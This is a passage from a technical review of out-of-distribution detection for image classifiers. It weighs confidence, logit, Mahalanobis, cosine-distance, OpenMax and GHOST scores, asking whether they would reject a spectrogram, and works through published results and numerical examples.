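| MNIST digits | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN house numbers | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, clipping hardly reduced the confidence. Scaling by a factor of 8.1 pushes every value above 0.12 past 1, and clipping then sets these values, about 88% of all colour values, to 1. This produces a valid image that is about two thirds white with coloured specks, and the CIFAR-10 network almost always assigns its predicted class more than 95% confidence. Training on noise nearly eliminated this high confidence on clipped images for both CIFAR datasets, although confidence still grew along the ray.

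The theorem applies most directly to a spectrogram that someone forgot to rescale. Audio software often expresses energy in decibels relative to the loudest point and cuts off everything below −80, so the values run from −80 to 0. Such an array equals −80 times a valid picture, which is the same spectrogram with light and dark reversed. For a network that expects values between 0 and 1, the array lies far out on a ray, at a factor well above all four medians for ordinary training. The table doesn't show how confident the network would be, because the array's values are all zero or negative and its direction therefore differs from that of the noise images. Checking the range of the values would catch this mistake without any detector.

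Hein and colleagues also measured ordinary networks on inputs they had not scaled up. A CIFAR-10 network gave blurred noise an average top probability of 0.825, compared with 0.949 for its own test photographs and 0.764 for photographs from CIFAR-100. MSP accepted 81.8% of the noise. By contrast, with a network trained on handwritten digits, MSP rejected plainly different inputs more reliably than similar ones. It accepted only 0.3% of grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, which had an average top probability of 0.492, but 37.4% of handwritten letters.

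### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Some evidence suggests that the digit network is the more typical case. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's predictions tend to move towards a fixed value as inputs become less like the training data. This value is often close to the optimal constant solution, which is the single prediction with the lowest average training loss if the network ignores its input. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so its optimal constant solution gives each class a probability of 0.1.

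They tested this on eight datasets, mostly of images, with three loss functions and with both convolutional networks and transformers. In one test, they gave sketches of ImageNet objects to a network trained on photographs of them. To measure how much the test images differed from the training images, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two sets, using features from a separate ImageNet network. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish them, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. As this score rose, the predictions moved closer to the constant, fairly consistently across datasets and networks.

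Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the features. In a trained network, the features of ordinary inputs lie mostly along a few directions that the next layer's weights amplify. When they rotated digits further or added more noise to CIFAR-10 images, a larger part of the features fell outside those directions. The signal therefore weakened from layer to layer, until the learned constants (the bₖ of the final layer and their counterparts in earlier layers) dominated the output. The output computed from these constants alone, with no signal, was close to the optimal constant solution. They found the same trends in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and in smaller networks with and without normalisation layers. For a simplified class of ReLU networks, they also showed mathematically that training pushes each layer's weights towards a single dominant direction, so that features outside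 it nearly vanish.

These results do not contradict Hein's theorem, because Hein and colleagues multiply an input's values without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues change its content and keep its scale roughly the same. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) similarly limits its claim that predictions diverge far from the training data to regression networks without normalisation, whose outputs are unbounded. It also warns that a plausible constant prediction can be more dangerous than a wildly wrong one, because it arouses less suspicion. That is a fair worry about regression, but a classifier with a detector is in a better position, because MSP rejects inputs whose ten class probabilities are all near 0.1.

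The threshold is essential, however. Kang and colleagues gave networks a task with a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One network learned to predict the reward of each action. With ten equally common classes, the constant prediction for naming any class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. This is lower than the reward for abstaining, so the network abstained more often as its predictions drifted towards the constant. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, however evenly it spread its probabilities.

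Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. When they altered digits specifically to fool the classifier, the features grew in every layer and the predictions moved away from the constant. The second exception, which is more relevant to sound, involved a network that estimated people's ages from photographs of faces. Its features shrank on blurred faces, as expected. With impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, the features grew, and the network estimated higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise contained something that the network used for its ordinary task, and the texture of a spectrogram could too.

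The main limit of this evidence is that the test inputs still had correct labels. They included rotated digits, sketches of known objects and blurred faces, but no new kinds of object and no sounds.

### Missing familiar features

If strange inputs produce small features, a detector can reject them without responding to anything new in them. Dietterich and Guyer named this idea in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022). In Garrepalli's summary, they argue that maximum-logit detection responds to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of novel ones. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applies the word "familiarity" to all scores that rank inputs by how likely they are to belong to a known class, including MSP.

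The formula for the logits makes the hypothesis plausible. Each logit is a sum of features, weighted by how well they support one class, and no term in it grows with novelty. A picture that shows half a truck and half an unknown machine can therefore keep a high "truck" logit, while a blurred photograph of a real truck may lose its features and score lower. If so, a detector would reject a spectrogram because it lacks features such as wheels and fur, and the unfamiliar pattern of its harmonics would not affect the score. The measurements by Kang and colleagues are consistent with the effect of missing features, since blur and rotation remove familiar features and the signal did shrink, but they don't test whether new features leave the score unchanged.

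Garrepalli's experiments come closer to that question, because they measure how much information about novelty the features hold, whether or not a score uses it. The method trains a second classifier, an "oracle", on the feature vectors of known and unknown images and then tests how well it separates new ones. A real detector could not do this, as it would need labelled examples of the unknown. The networks were ResNet-34s, and the oracle was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. In CIFAR-10, six classes were known and four unknown, and in CIFAR-100, 80 were known and 20 unknown. A further test gave the oracle features from a network that had trained on all the classes, including the "unknown" ones. These are the AUROCs, with the better of two oracle designs for each dataset:

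| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.734 | 0.675 |
| Maximum logit | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.443 | 0.441 |
| Oracle, ordinary features | 0.905 | 0.803 |
| Oracle, features trained on all classes | 0.987 | 0.822 |

On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit leaves a lot of the information in the features unused. Garrepalli also trained networks to both classify images and reconstruct them from their features. These features kept more information about the image, and the oracle's AUROC rose from 0.905 to 0.983, but the maximum logit's rose only from 0.776 to 0.787.

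With CIFAR-100, even the oracle does only moderately well. Garrepalli's explanation is that with more known classes, a new class is more likely to share features with one of them, and the shared features may overwhelm the new ones. This could also explain why MSP accepted Liang and colleagues' noise images far more often with CIFAR-100 than with CIFAR-10.

The local outlier factor compares an input's distance to its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own nearest neighbours. It did worse than guessing on both datasets. But it reached 0.660 on CIFAR-10 features from a network trained to place images of the same class close together, so a distance score may need features trained so that distance reflects class.

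The classifiers were rather weak, with about 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100. Garrepalli treats the oracle's AUROC as an upper limit, which seems too strong, because a random forest can fail to use information that another method would use. The unknown images were also ordinary photographs from the same collections. An oracle would probably separate spectrograms from photographs much more easily.

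### Two failures of feature-based detectors, and one of logits

Li and colleagues applied a similar analysis to ImageNet networks and were much more pessimistic. They argue that a feature-based detector measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, while a logit-based detector measures how uncertain the network is about which known label to give. Li and colleagues say neither measures whether the input comes from a different source, and they see no simple fix.

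Feature-based detectors can fail because the features of known and unknown inputs overlap. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. On ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier as an oracle to separate known from unknown features. The hardest unknown photographs came from ImageNet classes outside the standard thousand. The oracle's AUROC on these stayed below 0.95 even with features from DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

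The features may also differ in only a few directions, which the distance formula mixes with hundreds of irrelevant ones. To measure how much this hurts detection, Li and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the features vary most. They kept between 32 and 256 of these directions, choosing the number that worked best for each unknown dataset. Across four ImageNet networks, this raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But a choice that helped with one unknown dataset made the results worse on others, so nobody could have made it in advance. For spectrograms, this failure seems more likely than a complete overlap, because sounds and photographs probably do differ in some directions of a large feature vector, even if it is hard to know which ones.

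Logit scores have their own failures. All those that Li and colleagues tried did about as well as chance at detecting photographs of striped surfaces, a category in a standard texture dataset. A ResNet-50 was often highly confident about these photographs, possibly because stripes count as evidence for known ImageNet classes such as zebras and tigers. A steady hum or a held vowel also appears as parallel stripes in a spectrogram. The opposite error occurs with ordinary ImageNet photographs that show several known objects. The network is uncertain which label to give, so these photographs look unfamiliar, and the AUROC between them and photographs of unknown classes was only about 0.6.

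Combining both kinds of score did not reliably help. Adding Mahalanobis distance to MSP improved results on textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on plants and animals or on the harder unknown classes.

One could also bypass the classifier's features and train a generative model, which estimates how probable a picture is. Li and colleagues argue that this probability also differs from the quantity a detector needs. Suppose the known data contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, but a thousand dog breeds and ten cat breeds. A model that captures the frequency of each breed would rate any dog as 100 times less probable than any cat, though both are equally familiar. In practice, a diffusion transformer (a modern image generator) trained on ImageNet detected unfamiliar plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on textures. Although it had never trained on textures,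 it could often reconstruct them accurately from noisy versions.

The critique by Li and colleagues gives good reason not to assume that a network will catch a spectrogram, but it does not establish how often networks miss one. A score that measures uncertainty instead of strangeness can still work if the two usually occur together, and the results of Kang and colleagues suggest a reason why they often do. Li and colleagues call the error that remains with their ImageNet oracle "irreducible", but the oracle is a linear classifier, which can miss differences that a curved boundary would catch. Larger networks also do better. With MSP, the share of texture photographs accepted at the usual threshold fell from 71.0% with a ResNet-18 to 48.0% with the large DINOv2 transformer, which is still a poor result. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that overlapping features are especially a problem for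 unknowns that resemble the known classes.

### Two predictions for a spectrogram

The results on feature size lead to two opposite predictions. One can write the feature vector as its length r, the feature norm, times a direction u of length one. The logits are then

zₖ = r (wₖ · u) + bₖ

If a spectrogram activates the features only weakly, r is small and the logits shrink towards the constants bₖ. The top class has little support and little lead, so logit-based scores should expose the spectrogram. If its edges and textures activate the features strongly, and in a direction that favours one class, r multiplies that class's lead and the spectrogram looks familiar. A table with invented numbers for three classes, with all bₖ set to zero, shows the difference:

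| Input | r | wₖ · u | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known photograph | 12 | 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 6, 1.2, 0 | 0.99 | 6 | 6.01 |
| Weak activation | 2 | 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.60 |
| Strong activation, one class | 20 | 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 10, 2, 0 | 1.00 | 10 | 10.00 |
| Strong activation, all classes | 20 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 6, 6, 6 | 0.33 | 6 | 7.10 |

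All three scores reject the weakly activating input and accept the one that strongly favours a single class, which even looks more familiar than the photograph. When strong activation supports all classes equally, MSP rejects the input but the maximum logit and energy accept it. (A score that discards the feature norm, such as cosine distance, cannot tell the first three rows apart.)

Which prediction is right may depend on the recording. Many convolutional networks average each feature over all positions in the image before the final layer. A short word surrounded by silence leaves much of the spectrogram flat, so its few edges would contribute little to the average. Dense music or steady machine noise fills the spectrogram with texture and could produce much larger features. Comparing the feature norms and largest logits of spectrograms with those of test photographs would show which prediction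 holds for a given network and would take very little computing.

Transfer learning experiments give some indirect support to strong activation. Palanisamy and colleagues' sound classifiers performed better when they started from ImageNet weights, which suggests that filters learned from photographs respond differently to different sounds. Part of the gain may instead come from pretrained weights being easier to train from.

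This is evidence that the networks respond to sound, but not that a detector would miss it. Those networks had been trained on sounds, so their accuracy does not show how confidently the original ImageNet classifier would have assigned a dog's bark to an image class. A strong response in the early layers may also fade before it reaches the feature vector, since Kang and colleagues found the shrinkage mainly in the later layers.

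## Cosine distance between feature vectors as a measure of unfamiliarity

Cosine distance compares only the directions of two feature vectors, meaning the proportions among their features, and not their lengths. Scores computed from logits depend heavily on length, and a spectrogram may produce a much shorter or longer feature vector than a photograph. Cosine distance and logit-based scores can therefore each detect spectrograms that the other misses.

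### From stored means to a threshold

The cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Cosine distance is one minus this number. To use it, a detector needs something familiar to compare an input with, and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the average feature vector of each known class. Their method works on a finished classifier:

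1. Pass the training images through the network and record each feature vector.
2. Average the vectors of each class k to get its mean, μₖ, and store the means.
3. For a new input with feature vector h, compute cos(μₖ, h) for every class and keep the largest value.
4. Accept the input if this value reaches a threshold, set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. With 1,000 held-out photographs, the threshold is the 51st-lowest of their scores.

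The weights of the final layer can take the place of the means. The logit for class k already contains such a cosine:

zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ ‖h‖ cos(wₖ, h) + bₖ

The length of h is the same for every class, so the label depends mostly on the cosine. The other terms can still distort the score. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an unknown input may score highly because its assigned class has a long weight vector or a large constant, or because its own feature vector is long.

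A detector can also compare h with the feature vectors of individual training examples, as the nearest-neighbour detector in the NINCO tests does. That detector scales all vectors to length one. The squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors a and b is 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so Euclidean and cosine distance rank neighbours identically. For CIFAR-10 with 512 features, the detector must store 50,000 vectors, or 25.6 million numbers, whereas storing ten class means takes 5,120 numbers.

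Nguyen and colleagues tested how much of the benefit comes from discarding length and how much from using means. These are AUROCs in percent, averaged over several unknown datasets:

| Network and known classes | Unmodified | Cosine to weights | Cosine to means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.29 | 92.49 | 92.49 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.39 | 79.77 | 86.95 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.62 | 94.40 | 96.40 |
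| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.28 | 75.01 | 89.11 |

Ignoring the length of the feature vectors while still comparing them with the weights helps with one network and hurts with the other. Most of the gain comes from using the means instead of the weights, although people often credit it to the cosine. Choosing the label by cosine to the weights lowers accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, so direction alone is nearly enough for classification.

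The vectors also have to come from late in the network. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the same method had an AUROC of 53.59% with features from before the first main block of layers and 96.40% with the final feature vector.

There is also a theoretical argument for using the cosine. Nguyen and colleagues consider adjusting the final layer's weights to make the network less sure about a typical member of class k. They show that the effect on another input, suitably normalised, is the cosine between that input's features and the class mean, times a factor that depends on the predicted probabilities. A low cosine thus means that the adjustment has little effect on the other input. But the factor varies from input to input, so the argument supports combining the cosine with confidence at least as well as it supports using the cosine alone.

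### The same inputs under four scores

Suppose a network has two features and its "truck" class has the mean (3, 4), which has length 5. The truck weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the constant is zero. For the Mahalanobis distance, suppose trucks vary with a standard deviation of 2 along the direction of the mean and 0.5 at right angles to it. The table uses the squared form of that distance given earlier.

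| Feature vector | Cosine to mean | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 3.5), an ordinary truck | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.96 | 4.9 |
| (0.3, 0.4), weak activation | 1.00 | 4.50 | 5.06 | 0.5 |
| (8, 0), one strong feature | 0.60 | 6.40 | 163.85 | 4.8 |
| (6, 8), double strength | 1.00 | 5.00 | 6.25 | 10.0 |

The input (0.3, 0.4) has truck features in exactly the right proportions, but at a tenth of the usual strength. Its cosine similarity is higher than the ordinary truck's, and only its low logit of 0.5 shows that it is unfamiliar. The input (8, 0) has a logit of 4.8, almost that of the ordinary truck, because a large amount of one feature makes up for the absence of the other, but its cosine similarity is only 0.6. Neither score identifies (6, 8) as unfamiliar, because its cosine similarity is 1 and its logit is twice that of the class mean.

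Euclidean distance responds to all three, at least in this example. Its formula shows how it mixes length and direction:

‖h − μ‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖μ‖² − 2 ‖h‖ ‖μ‖ cos(h, μ)

When the feature vector h is very short, its Euclidean distance from the class mean μ is close to ‖μ‖, whatever direction h points in. That is large compared with the ordinary truck's distance of 0.71, but real networks have hundreds of features, and small deviations add up. If each of 512 features differs from the class mean by 0.22, the distance is about 5. A threshold that accepts photographs with deviations of this size would also accept the weakly activated input.

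Mahalanobis distance increases only slightly with changes in strength here, because trucks vary a lot in strength, but increases sharply with changes in proportion. If the two standard deviations were swapped, it would do the opposite. Adapting to the data in this way requires estimating how every pair of features varies together, which for 512 features means 131,328 values.

The results can vary erratically with the network and the type of image. In the ImageNet tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance with a ResNet-50 accepted 97.0% of unfamiliar plants and animals and 55.8% of textures. With MobileNetV2, a smaller network, it accepted 62.1% of the plants and animals and 92.4% of the textures.

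### Why unrelated inputs can have a high cosine

Many networks apply a ReLU just before the final feature vector, so no feature is negative. Two vectors without negative entries can't be more than 90 degrees apart, and unrelated ones are usually much closer. For many independent features with the same distribution, the cosine similarity between two unrelated vectors is roughly the square of the average feature divided by the average squared feature. If the features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is (1/4)/(1/3), or 0.75. If they come from a bell curve centred on zero and the ReLU has set the negative values to zero, it is about 0.32.

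Trained networks also show a substantial cosine for unknown inputs. In *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured the cosine between feature vectors and the weights of the predicted class. In an ordinarily trained network, it averaged 0.69 (about 46 degrees) for known inputs and 0.47 (about 62 degrees) for unknown ones. Non-negative features only partly explain the unknown inputs' cosine, since weights can be negative. The classifier also picks the class whose weights fit the input best, and with many classes, one is likely to fit somewhat.

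Features that nearly every picture activates contribute to every cosine and can outweigh the features that distinguish the classes. A high baseline similarity isn't a problem in itself, as long as known inputs still score higher.

Centring removes this common part by subtracting the average feature vector of the whole training set from the class means and the input before computing the cosine. If the example has one other class, equally common, with the mean (0, 5), the overall average is (1.5, 4.5) and the centred truck mean is (1.5, −0.5). The weakly activated input (0.3, 0.4) becomes (−1.2, −4.1), and its cosine with the truck mean falls from 1 to 0.04. Its cosine with the other class is −0.04, so the detector now rejects it. The ordinary truck's cosine with the truck mean stays at 0.99.

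Centring does not help with every input. The input (8, 0) becomes (6.5, −4.5), and its cosine with the truck mean rises from 0.6 to 0.96. This example exaggerates the effect because, with only two classes, the centred means lie on a single line. But it shows that centring changes which inputs a cosine detector misses and may well create new misses. Nguyen and colleagues use uncentred vectors.

### Open-space risk and the cone

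In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) draw on the theory of open-set recognition, which defines open-space risk as the risk of giving a known label to data far from all training examples. The definition doesn't specify how to measure "far" or in which space. Bendale and Boult measure it between vectors inside the network, because distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to content.

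A cosine threshold is unsatisfactory if theaim is to accept only a bounded region around each class mean. A threshold of 0.9 accepts every vector within about 26 degrees of a mean. These vectors form a cone that starts at the origin and extends without limit. Its radius is 2.4 at a distance of 5 along its axis, and 484 at a distance of 1,000. Bendale and Boult object that two vectors can be separated by a small angle and still be very far apart. A threshold on Euclidean distance accepts only a ball around each mean. A threshold on a logit is even more permissive than a cosine threshold, because it accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary.

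How much this matters in practice is less clear. Pixel values have limits, so feature vectors do too, and no valid image reaches most of the cone. The tip is a more realistic concern because it contains every weakly activated input whose feature vector points in the right direction. According to the familiarity hypothesis, logit scores respond to the absence of familiar features. Cosine distance lacks that advantage for these inputs because it ignores the length of the feature vector.

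### OpenMax and the fooling images

Bendale and Boult built these ideas into OpenMax, a replacement for the softmax that adds an "unknown" class without retraining the network. OpenMax compares lists of logits. Bendale and Boult call the layer that holds them "penultimate", but it has one score per class, so it comes after the feature vector h. Unlike the features discussed above, logits can be negative, which matters when comparing OpenMax's results with others.

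For each known class, OpenMax stores the average list of logits over the training images that the network labelled correctly. It then measures how far those images lie from the average and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. For a new input at distance d from a class average, the fitted curve gives the probability that the input is an outlier for that class:

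P(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/s)^κ)

where τ, s and κ set the curve's position, scale and shape. OpenMax lowers the ten largest logits according to these probabilities, most strongly for the top class, and adds up the amounts it removes to form the logit for "unknown".

Suppose the two largest logits are 12 and 4, the rest are zero, and the outlier probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. The top class has a rank weight of 0.9, so it keeps 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 of its logit, or 3.36. The runner-up has a weight of 0.8 and keeps 0.6 of its logit, or 2.4. The removed amounts, 8.64 and 1.6, give "unknown" a logit of 10.24. After a softmax over all the classes, "unknown" wins easily and OpenMax rejects the input. (The paper's printed formula has the exponential term where its description calls for the outlier probability. Taken literally, it would penalise inputs for being close to the mean.)

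The test used AlexNet, which is about 57% accurate on ImageNet, and 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 were ordinary ImageNet photographs, 15,000 showed unknown classes, and 15,000 were fooling images, which an algorithm had generated to make a network confidently recognize things no person would see. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than the plain network. Bendale and Boult also plot the results for fooling images separately and report that OpenMax rejects them very well.

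"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" argues that a real photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits of other sharks and large fish. A fooling image for "hammerhead" raises that logit but leaves the related ones low, so its logits are very different from the class average. To get past OpenMax, an image would need a high hammerhead score and roughly the right pattern across the other 999 classes.

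A spectrogram that happened to trigger one class would probably have the wrong pattern too, so OpenMax could catch it, but this is an inference because the test contained no sound. Bendale and Boult also describe unknown images whose pattern is close to a class average but whose overall activation is low. These images pass the distance check, so OpenMax also rejects any input whose top probability is below a threshold.

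The main experiments measured distance with a weighted sum of Euclidean and cosine distance. Using either distance alone did only marginally worse. The choice of distance made little difference for a whole list of 1,000 logits.

*GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz, Boult and colleagues, 2025) cites a later large-scale evaluation in which OpenMax did worse than some simple baselines.

### Experiments that disagree about cosine

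Cosine distance to class means does well in the main comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over six unknown datasets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet. The CIFAR network is a DenseNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.7 | 80.1 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Energy | 26.6 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 62.4 |
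| Mahalanobis | 31.4 | 55.4 | 87.4 | 63.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 16.6 | 42.3 | 54.3 | not tested |
| Cosine to means | 18.2 | 41.8 | 38.9 | 52.8 |

Nearest neighbour is slightly better than the cosine method on CIFAR-10. With MobileNetV2, the cosine method has a lower FPR95 than energy but also a lower AUROC (84.39% against 84.91%). Nguyen and colleagues describe nearest neighbour as a Euclidean method, but they also note that scaling its features to length one improves it greatly. If their version does this, the methods in the last two rows both measure angles and differ only in what they compare the input with.

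The averages also hide that cosine distance does best on textures. With CIFAR-100, it accepts 20.4% of texture images, against 84.2% for energy, but it accepts 88.4% of scene photographs, which is worse than energy's 79.2%. Spectrograms of dense sound look more like textures than scenes, so this result is mildly encouraging for using cosine distance on audio. It is also consistent with the NINCO tests, where the two cosine detectors failed on far fewer networks than Mahalanobis distance did.

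*Reconstruction guided Meta-learning for Few Shot Open Set Recognition* (Nag, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2021) also found cosine distance better than Euclidean distance, in a quite different setting. Its system is given one or five examples of each of five new classes and has to recognise further examples of them while rejecting other classes. The largest contrary result comes from *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which trained a network on spectrograms of radio signals to tell transmitters of the same type apart. Three transmitters were known and three unknown, and all six sent the same audio clip.

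The next table shows these results and a comparison by Wu and colleagues, who trained networks with an additional set of 300,000 unknown images.

| Test | How the system used the distance | Measure | Cosine | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, Nag and colleagues | In training | AUROC | 85.3% | 81.4% |
| Brand logos, Nag and colleagues | In training | AUROC | 72.9% | 50.6% |
| ImageNet subset, Nag and colleagues | In training | AUROC | 69.9% | 52.8% |
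| CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues | In training | AUROC | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues | In training | AUROC | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Radio transmitters, Wang and colleagues | To score a trained network | Unknowns rejected | 44.4% | 89.2% |

In every test here where cosine distance performs best, it was also used to shape the features during training, so these tests don't show which distance works best on a finished classifier. Wu and colleagues push the features of the additional unknown images towards directions perpendicular to every class's weights. After this training, the average cosine for unseen unknown inputs falls from 0.47 to nearly zero. Their Euclidean version pushes features away from the weights without steering them into unused directions, which they suggest is why it performs worse. A cosine detector added to an ordinary photograph classifier uses features that were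 not trained to separate unknown images from known ones.

The few-shot results are even harder to interpret because Nag and colleagues use a second small network, rather than a distance threshold, to decide which inputs to reject. This network uses the class probabilities, the feature vector and a measure of how well the system could reconstruct a standard example of each class. On the logos, switching to Euclidean distance also cut classification accuracy from 66.2% to 48.7%, so the whole system had become worse. The ImageNet result is easier to interpret because accuracy stayed at 79.1% and only the detection of unknown classes suffered.

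Although this system is trained with cosine, it also relies on distance. Before the second network sees a feature vector, the system divides it by its distance to the nearest class average, calculated by adding up the differences in all features. An input far from every class therefore gets a shorter vector. When Nag and colleagues removed this step, the AUROC fell from 73.0% to 56.7% on logos and from 85.3% to 78.6% on traffic signs.

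The radio test applied the OpenMax procedure to a trained network. The choice of distance hardly affected the known transmitters, which the system identified correctly about 93.5% of the time. But with cosine distance alone, the system rejected only 44.36% of signals from unknown transmitters, compared with 89.21% with Euclidean distance and 93.35% with the sum of the two.

The most likely reason is the kind of vector that Wang and colleagues compare. As they describe it, the vector contains one number per known class after a ReLU, so with three known transmitters it has only three numbers, none of them negative. If a known transmitter typically gives (10, 0, 0) and an unknown one gives (1, 0, 0), the cosine distance between them is 0, but the Euclidean distance is 9. With so few directions available, length carries most of the information. In the OpenMax experiment, the vectors had 1,000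 numbers, and discarding length did little harm.

The radio result is weak evidence about photograph classifiers, because the transmitters' signals closely resemble each other and the network was trained on such signals. It still suggests that cosine distance could miss audio. If a classifier has few known classes and its detector uses the logits or a very short feature vector, an unfamiliar input's vector can easily point in nearly the same direction as a known class.

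### Putting length back into the score

Recent work has mostly moved towards scores that combine direction with strength. NNGuide multiplies the classifier's confidence by the input's cosine similarity to a sample of training data. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose it as their main comparison because it led a public ranking for ImageNet. In the two-feature example, a simple version multiplies the logit by the cosine. The ordinary truck then scores 4.85, the weakly activated input 0.5 and (8, 0) 2.88, so a single threshold can reject the last two and accept the truck. The double-strength input (6, 8) is still accepted because it scores 10.

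GHOST also covers that case. For every class and every feature, it stores the mean and standard deviation over the correctly labelled training images. For a new input, it takes the predicted class and adds up how many standard deviations each feature is from its mean:

s = |h₁ − μ₁|/σ₁ + |h₂ − μ₂|/σ₂ + …

It then divides the top logit by s. If both standard deviations in the example are 1, the scores are as follows:

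| Feature vector | Logit | s | GHOST score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 3.5), an ordinary truck | 4.9 | 1.0 | 4.90 |
| (0.3, 0.4), weak activation | 0.5 | 6.3 | 0.08 |
| (8, 0), one strong feature | 4.8 | 9.0 | 0.53 |
| (6, 8), double strength | 10.0 | 7.0 | 1.43 |

Any threshold between 1.43 and 4.90 separates the truck from all three strange inputs. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that an unknown input tends to have an unusual feature norm, even when its direction overlaps with that of a known class. They also criticise Euclidean and cosine distance for treating every class alike, even though a feature may vary widely in one class and hardly at all in another. They report statistically significant improvements over earlier methods on several ImageNet networks and four sets of unknown images.

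GHOST needs less data than a full Mahalanobis distance because it ignores how features vary together. It can therefore miss an input whose features each have ordinary values but in a combination that never occurs among photographs. Dividing the top logit by s also gives misleading scores when the logit is negative. With a logit of −3, raising s from 1 to 10 changes the score from −3 to −0.3, so a more unusual input looks more familiar. Top logits are probably positive for most photographs, but this may not be true for spectrograms.

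Work on networks that learn without labels also suggests that the length of a feature vector is informative. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) studies a method that trains a network to give similar feature vectors to different crops of the same image. A second part of the training objective keeps the vectors from all becoming alike by pushing them towards a bell-shaped distribution in which length and direction are independent. The paper shows that matching the crops works against this independence. If the crops of image i all have vectors of length ρᵢ and their directions disagree by an amount Dᵢ, the image adds ρᵢ² × Dᵢ to the training loss. Suppose two images have disagreements of 1 and 4, and one must have vectors of length 1 and the other vectors of length 2. Giving the longer vectors to the first image adds 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 8 to the loss,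 while giving them to the second adds 1 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 17. Training therefore gives shorter vectors to ambiguous images, whose crops disagree more.

Their measurements agree with this, since the photographs of black-footed ferrets furthest from the class centre in cosine similarity tend to have the shortest vectors. Das and Chaudhari then changed the training objective so that length could depend on direction, and they report that images from outside the training domain can be reliably detected by the length of the resulting vectors, without any labels. This is indirect evidence about ordinary classifiers, which are trained on labels and not by matching crops. It also concerns only short vectors, whereas Nguyen and colleagues observed that unknown inputs can have long feature vectors, and Kang and colleagues found that vectors shrink or grow depending on the kind of image.

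A spectrogram's feature vector could be unusually short or unusually long, so a detector that looks only for short vectors may miss it. A simple alternative is to keep the cosine test and add a permitted range for the vector's length (its norm). If each check rejects at most 2.5% of ordinary photographs, together they reject at most 5%, the usual allowance. The length check requires no retraining and no examples of sound, but the cosine threshold would have to be looser to stay within that allowance. A spectrogram whose feature vector has an ordinary length and a familiar direction would still pass.

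## How the choice of image datasets changes the result

In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, cosine distance caught most textures but missed most scenes, with the same network and training data. Such differences are common, and a detector's published score depends heavily on which unknown inputs the researchers chose, which have nearly always been images.

### Two tests built from CIFAR

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 small colour photographs, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of 10, so it provides only 500 training photographs per class instead of 5,000.

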